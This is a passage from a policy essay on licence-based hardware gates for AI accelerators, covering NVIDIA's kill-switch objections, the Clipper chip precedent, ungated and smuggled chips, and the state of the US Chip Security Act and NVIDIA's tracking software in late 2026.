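Rules about refusals can limit abuse under any of these arrangements. A law or treaty could list the permitted grounds for refusing a licence and give owners a right of appeal. The length of the licence determines how long an owner has to appeal before the chips stop. With 90-day licences renewed halfway through, an owner would have 45 days. One-day licences renewed the same way would leave 12 hours, so the authoriser would have to issue temporary licences during an appeal.

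### The case against any switch

NVIDIA argued in August 2025 that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It said that good security uses several layers of protection so that one flaw can't shut down a whole system, and that a kill switch deliberately creates a single point of failure. The company says its GPUs are in machines such as CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars.

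A narrow rule could leave most of those machines alone by covering only high-end data-center accelerators and exempting the smaller chips in scanners and cars. Castro, who opposes all such controls, considers fixed sets of chips much narrower than licences and significantly less controversial. But a narrow rule would not protect a hospital that runs its diagnostic model in a cloud data center, because the model may use the same accelerators as a training run.

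Expiring licences address another part of NVIDIA's objection to controls that can remotely disable GPUs without the user's knowledge or consent. The owner knows in advance how much computation remains on the licence, and the chip needs no hidden command that a hacker could learn to send. A hacker could still attack the servers that issue licences, a risk that chips without gates do not have.

NVIDIA also compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. That comparison fits an "off" signal better than a licence, which is more like a car that needs a new permit every few months to keep running. The owner could plan for each expiry date but would still need someone else's approval to use something he had paid for. Better engineering can't remove that objection, so a government would have to justify the restriction by the danger it prevents, as it does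 with permits for other hazardous equipment.

In its statement, NVIDIA uses the Clipper chip as a historical example. The US National Security Agency introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls, but the government kept the keys needed to decrypt them. NVIDIA argues that this created a central target for attackers, that researchers found fundamental flaws, and that the backdoor itself undermined users' trust.

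Some of Clipper's problems would not apply to a gate. Clipper's encryption method was secret, so outsiders could not examine it properly, whereas a gate's designers could publish everything except the private signing keys. Anyone who stole Clipper's stored keys could have listened to private calls, but a thief with an authoriser's signing key could let chips run without permission and could not use the key to read their data.

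Other problems with the Clipper chip would carry over to training gates. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the chip protected its government-access data with a checksum of only 16 bits. A user needed about 65,000 attempts to forge data that passed the check, and could then make encrypted calls that the government could not decrypt. Evasion by users is also the main risk for a gate on training. Two agencies each held half of every Clipper key, but both belonged to the US government, so the arrangement gave foreign buyers little reassurance. Buyers could also get encryption without Clipper, much as they could buy accelerators without a gate.

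The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law raises a related objection to a milder measure, arguing that requiring chips to verify their location would create new weaknesses in the systems that use them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports location checks, replies that chips already transmit detailed data about temperature and power use, so adding location would require little technical change. That reply is less convincing for a gate, which needs new circuits or firmware that can stop the chip. Publishing gate designs and having independent testers attack them would be a better answer, but no gate has yet gone through this process.

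Castro's economic objection is that gates would raise costs for American chipmakers without adding anything customers want. The added cost depends on the design. Security blocks might take up 1–2% of a chip, while encrypting the traffic between GPUs slowed training by 10–13% in tests. Governments could give buyers a reason to accept a gate. One proposal, from rebuilding.tech, is a security certificate for chips, with tighter export controls only for less secure chips. A manufacturer could then sell certified chips to customers who could not buy uncertified ones.

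A chip can arouse suspicion even without a gate. According to 3DTested, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA executives in the summer of 2025 over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a GPU that the United States had recently allowed the company to export to China. NVIDIA published a denial in English and Chinese.

A public design would let Chinese engineers confirm what a gate does, but they would also confirm that a foreign authoriser could stop their chips. China would have good reason to refuse such chips unless it was one of the signers. Openness is therefore a stronger reply under a treaty that both sides have accepted than under export controls aimed at one of them.

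### Chips sold before the gate

By one estimate, gated chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace ungated ones in the clusters that train the most capable models. Counting from January 2027, this would happen between autumn 2030 and late 2034. If the estimate includes development, and development takes 18 months to four years as CNAS expects, replacing the ungated chips would take the remaining 2.2 to 3.9 years.

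Growth in chip sales would do much of the work. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If that continued, the total computing power in use would double at about the same rate. Suppose every new chip had a gate from a certain date and nobody retired an old one. After *t* months, the ungated share of computing power would be

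2<sup>−*t*/9</sup>.

The ungated share would fall to a half after nine months, a quarter after 18 and an eighth after 27. After 3.9 years it would be less than 3%. These results depend heavily on growth, which has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold. If doubling took 18 months, the ungated share after 27 months would be 35%.

Ungated chips' share of the world's computing power can also fall without their number falling. An owner of 100,000 ungated H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 29 days, however many gated chips other people had bought. Better training methods would make the old chips more useful too. Robi Rahman uses an estimate that methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, 27 months of progress would let the same hardware train models that had previously needed about 12 times as much computation, while its share of the world's computing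 power would have fallen only to an eighth of what it was.

Some of the ungated chips are already beyond their sellers' control. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each were as fast as an H100 and one developer used them all together, they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about six and a half days. The chips are probably spread among many owners and include slower models, but a developer would need only a fraction of them for a large run.

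NVIDIA describes the problem as much smaller. In October 2026 it called the known diversion of controlled American products "a drop in the ocean" beside China's existing capacity, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. The two positions are partly compatible, because NVIDIA was referring to cases that authorities and journalists had found, while the higher figure is an estimate that includes undetected smuggling. If China's existing capacity is as large as NVIDIA suggests, a gate on new chips would also achieve less.

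The old, ungated chips will eventually go out of use. Accelerators have a working life of around three years, so most of those bought just before the gate's introduction would be out of ordinary service by the end of that time. An owner who valued them for being ungated might keep them running longer and accept more failures.

A deadline announced in advance would encourage stockpiling. At the current rate of growth, the world's stock of computing power doubles every nine months, so each nine-month delay in introducing a gate would double the ungated stock. An early gate in firmware might therefore do more good than a stronger one in silicon three years later, provided that the owners of most concern could not bypass it.

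Authorisers could also use access to new chips to reduce the old stock. For example, a developer might have to surrender or register its ungated accelerators before receiving licences for gated ones. That would work on companies that wanted to stay at the frontier, but not on smugglers' customers, who could not buy new chips legally anyway.

### Makers outside the scheme

The calculation above assumes that every manufacturer takes part. If a share *g* of new computing power has gates, and total computing power grows from 1 to 8 over 27 months, the ungated part grows from 1 to

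1 + 7(1 − *g*).

| New computing power with gates | Ungated share after 27 months | Ungated computing power compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5% | The same |
| 90% | 21% | 1.7 times |
| 70% | 39% | 3.1 times |
| 50% | 56% | 4.5 times |

Even with 90% participation, the world's ungated computing power would grow by 70% in the 27 months after the gate was introduced. Gated chips would dominate the market, but a developer looking for ungated ones would have more to choose from than before.

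A US rule could cover NVIDIA, AMD and the American cloud companies that design their own accelerators. It would not cover Chinese manufacturers, which could use the absence of American controls as a selling point. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* predicts that they would advertise their chips as "tracking-free", and that American allies would have to choose between higher performance and what they might see as better privacy. A gate that could stop the chip would give Chinese manufacturers a stronger sales argument than tracking does.

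American manufacturers would lose fewer sales in China, because they have already lost most of that market to export controls. NVIDIA has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, as Eastland reports. The larger commercial risk is in countries that can buy from either American or Chinese manufacturers.

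Working through chip factories could bring gates to more companies' chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made more than 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. If TSMC refused to make accelerators without gates, most chip designers would have to add them or go without the best manufacturing. But such a rule would be hard to enforce. CSIS also reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

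China could also make more of its own chips. The pending Match Act would slow this by pressing American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The main suppliers include ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. After a period of negotiation with allies, the United States would apply its controls to companies abroad. The bill would originally have banned companies from maintaining equipment already in China, but a late change would let them do so with American permission.

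Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American controls on chips and hardware will not by themselves prevent China from developing advanced AI. A gate imposed by one country has the same weakness. An American gate could make large training runs harder for companies that depend on American chips, but a worldwide limit on training would need China's manufacturers to take part.

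### American law in December 2026

No American law in force requires a gate on AI chips. The nearest measure is the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 that would require exporters to keep track of chips but not to disable them. Earlier that month, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who became one of the bill's first supporters, intended to propose rules both for tracking exported chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up.

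The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its central requirement. Within a year of the law's enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could check whether someone had illegally diverted them. The mechanism could use hardware, firmware, software or physical security. An earlier draft, from the House Rules Committee (2025), describes the main options:

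- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular certificates from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips
- location checks in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server
- other methods that the Commerce Department approves.

Commerce could therefore choose inspections and paperwork, without adding any function to the chip. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that the text calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced. An owner who knew the date could bring missing chips back for the visit or move suspicious equipment away.

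Location checks would be harder to evade and may also cost less. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University concluded in September 2026 that they were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote the CSET report, *Tracking AI Chips*.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, questioned whether the checks would work, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's representatives had said privately that of course they could do it, but had never put this in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that working prototypes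 of location checks already exist on H100s. It criticises trade groups for demanding proof at a global scale before allowing the deployment that could provide it.

The March text would do little to bring gates into use. It applies to chips in foreign countries, so it would not affect a developer training in the United States. It also limits Commerce to techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect, which would probably exclude a gate that engineers still have to develop. Two other provisions might do more. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that Commerce would have to study additional safeguards against misuse, and DQIndia describes a version that raised the possibility of "workload verification methods". Officials could use such methods to learn what kind of work a chip was doing, but not to stop it.

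By early November the Senate had put the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act into its version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include all three in the final bill. Eastland's sources said the measures had changed little.

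The Chip Security Act was not law as of 4 December 2026. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, although it has passed one every year for half a century. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline and becomes law in December 2026, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that he would return to the missing half of his original idea in 2027, with a bill requiring licences to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to check its licence before going online. This is the closest any announced American bill has come to a hardware gate. A chip that checked its licence only at startup could keep training until someone restarted it. For the licence to act as a deadman's switch, it would also have to expire while the chip was running.

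The proposal's political prospects are uncertain. Foster's party takes control of the House in January 2027, which could help him get a hearing. But requiring an operating licence would give the government far more power over owners than the Chip Security Act does, and even that milder bill took more than 18 months to reach the final defence package.

### NVIDIA's tracking requirement

NVIDIA introduced its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software in December 2025, before Congress acted, and let customers choose whether to install it. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling because an operator with something to hide could decline to install it.

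In November 2026 NVIDIA reportedly told cloud companies in Southeast Asia that they had to enrol to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. On 30 November it extended the requirement to cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

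These providers will use the software to show the Commerce Department's auditors which chips they have and where those chips are. NVIDIA will also visit customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that it gave no start date and did not explain how auditors would verify locations.

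In its August 2025 statement, NVIDIA contrasted kill switches with optional software under the user's control. Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for these providers, but it still can't disable a GPU. If a provider removed the software or moved its chips, NVIDIA could refuse to sell it more chips. That could be a serious threat to a company in a market where computing power doubles every nine months. But it would not stop a training run on the chips the company already had, and a buyer who never expected to deal with NVIDIA again could ignore it.

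The software works on chips already in use, including H100s, so it could help auditors keep track of ungated chips while manufacturers develop gated ones. But the roughly 100,000 GPUs it covers are fewer than a quarter of the number that smugglers are thought to have taken into China in two years, and smuggled chips are the least likely to run it.

Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. Chinese companies can rent accelerators in Malaysia or Singapore without importing any. On 17 November the Commerce Department announced limits on shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries where Chinese developers had rented them, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. New rules on remote access took effect two days later, and NVIDIA has said it will apply them worldwide. The Remote Access Security Act, another bill before Congress, would give Commerce explicit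 authority over such rentals.

A licence system would face the same problem, because a licence is issued for a chip and not for the person who rents it. An authoriser that discovered a forbidden customer could refuse to renew the provider's licences, but that would also stop every lawful customer's work on the same chips. To avoid this, the provider would have to check its customers' identities and close the offender's account, as cloud companies already can without a gate.
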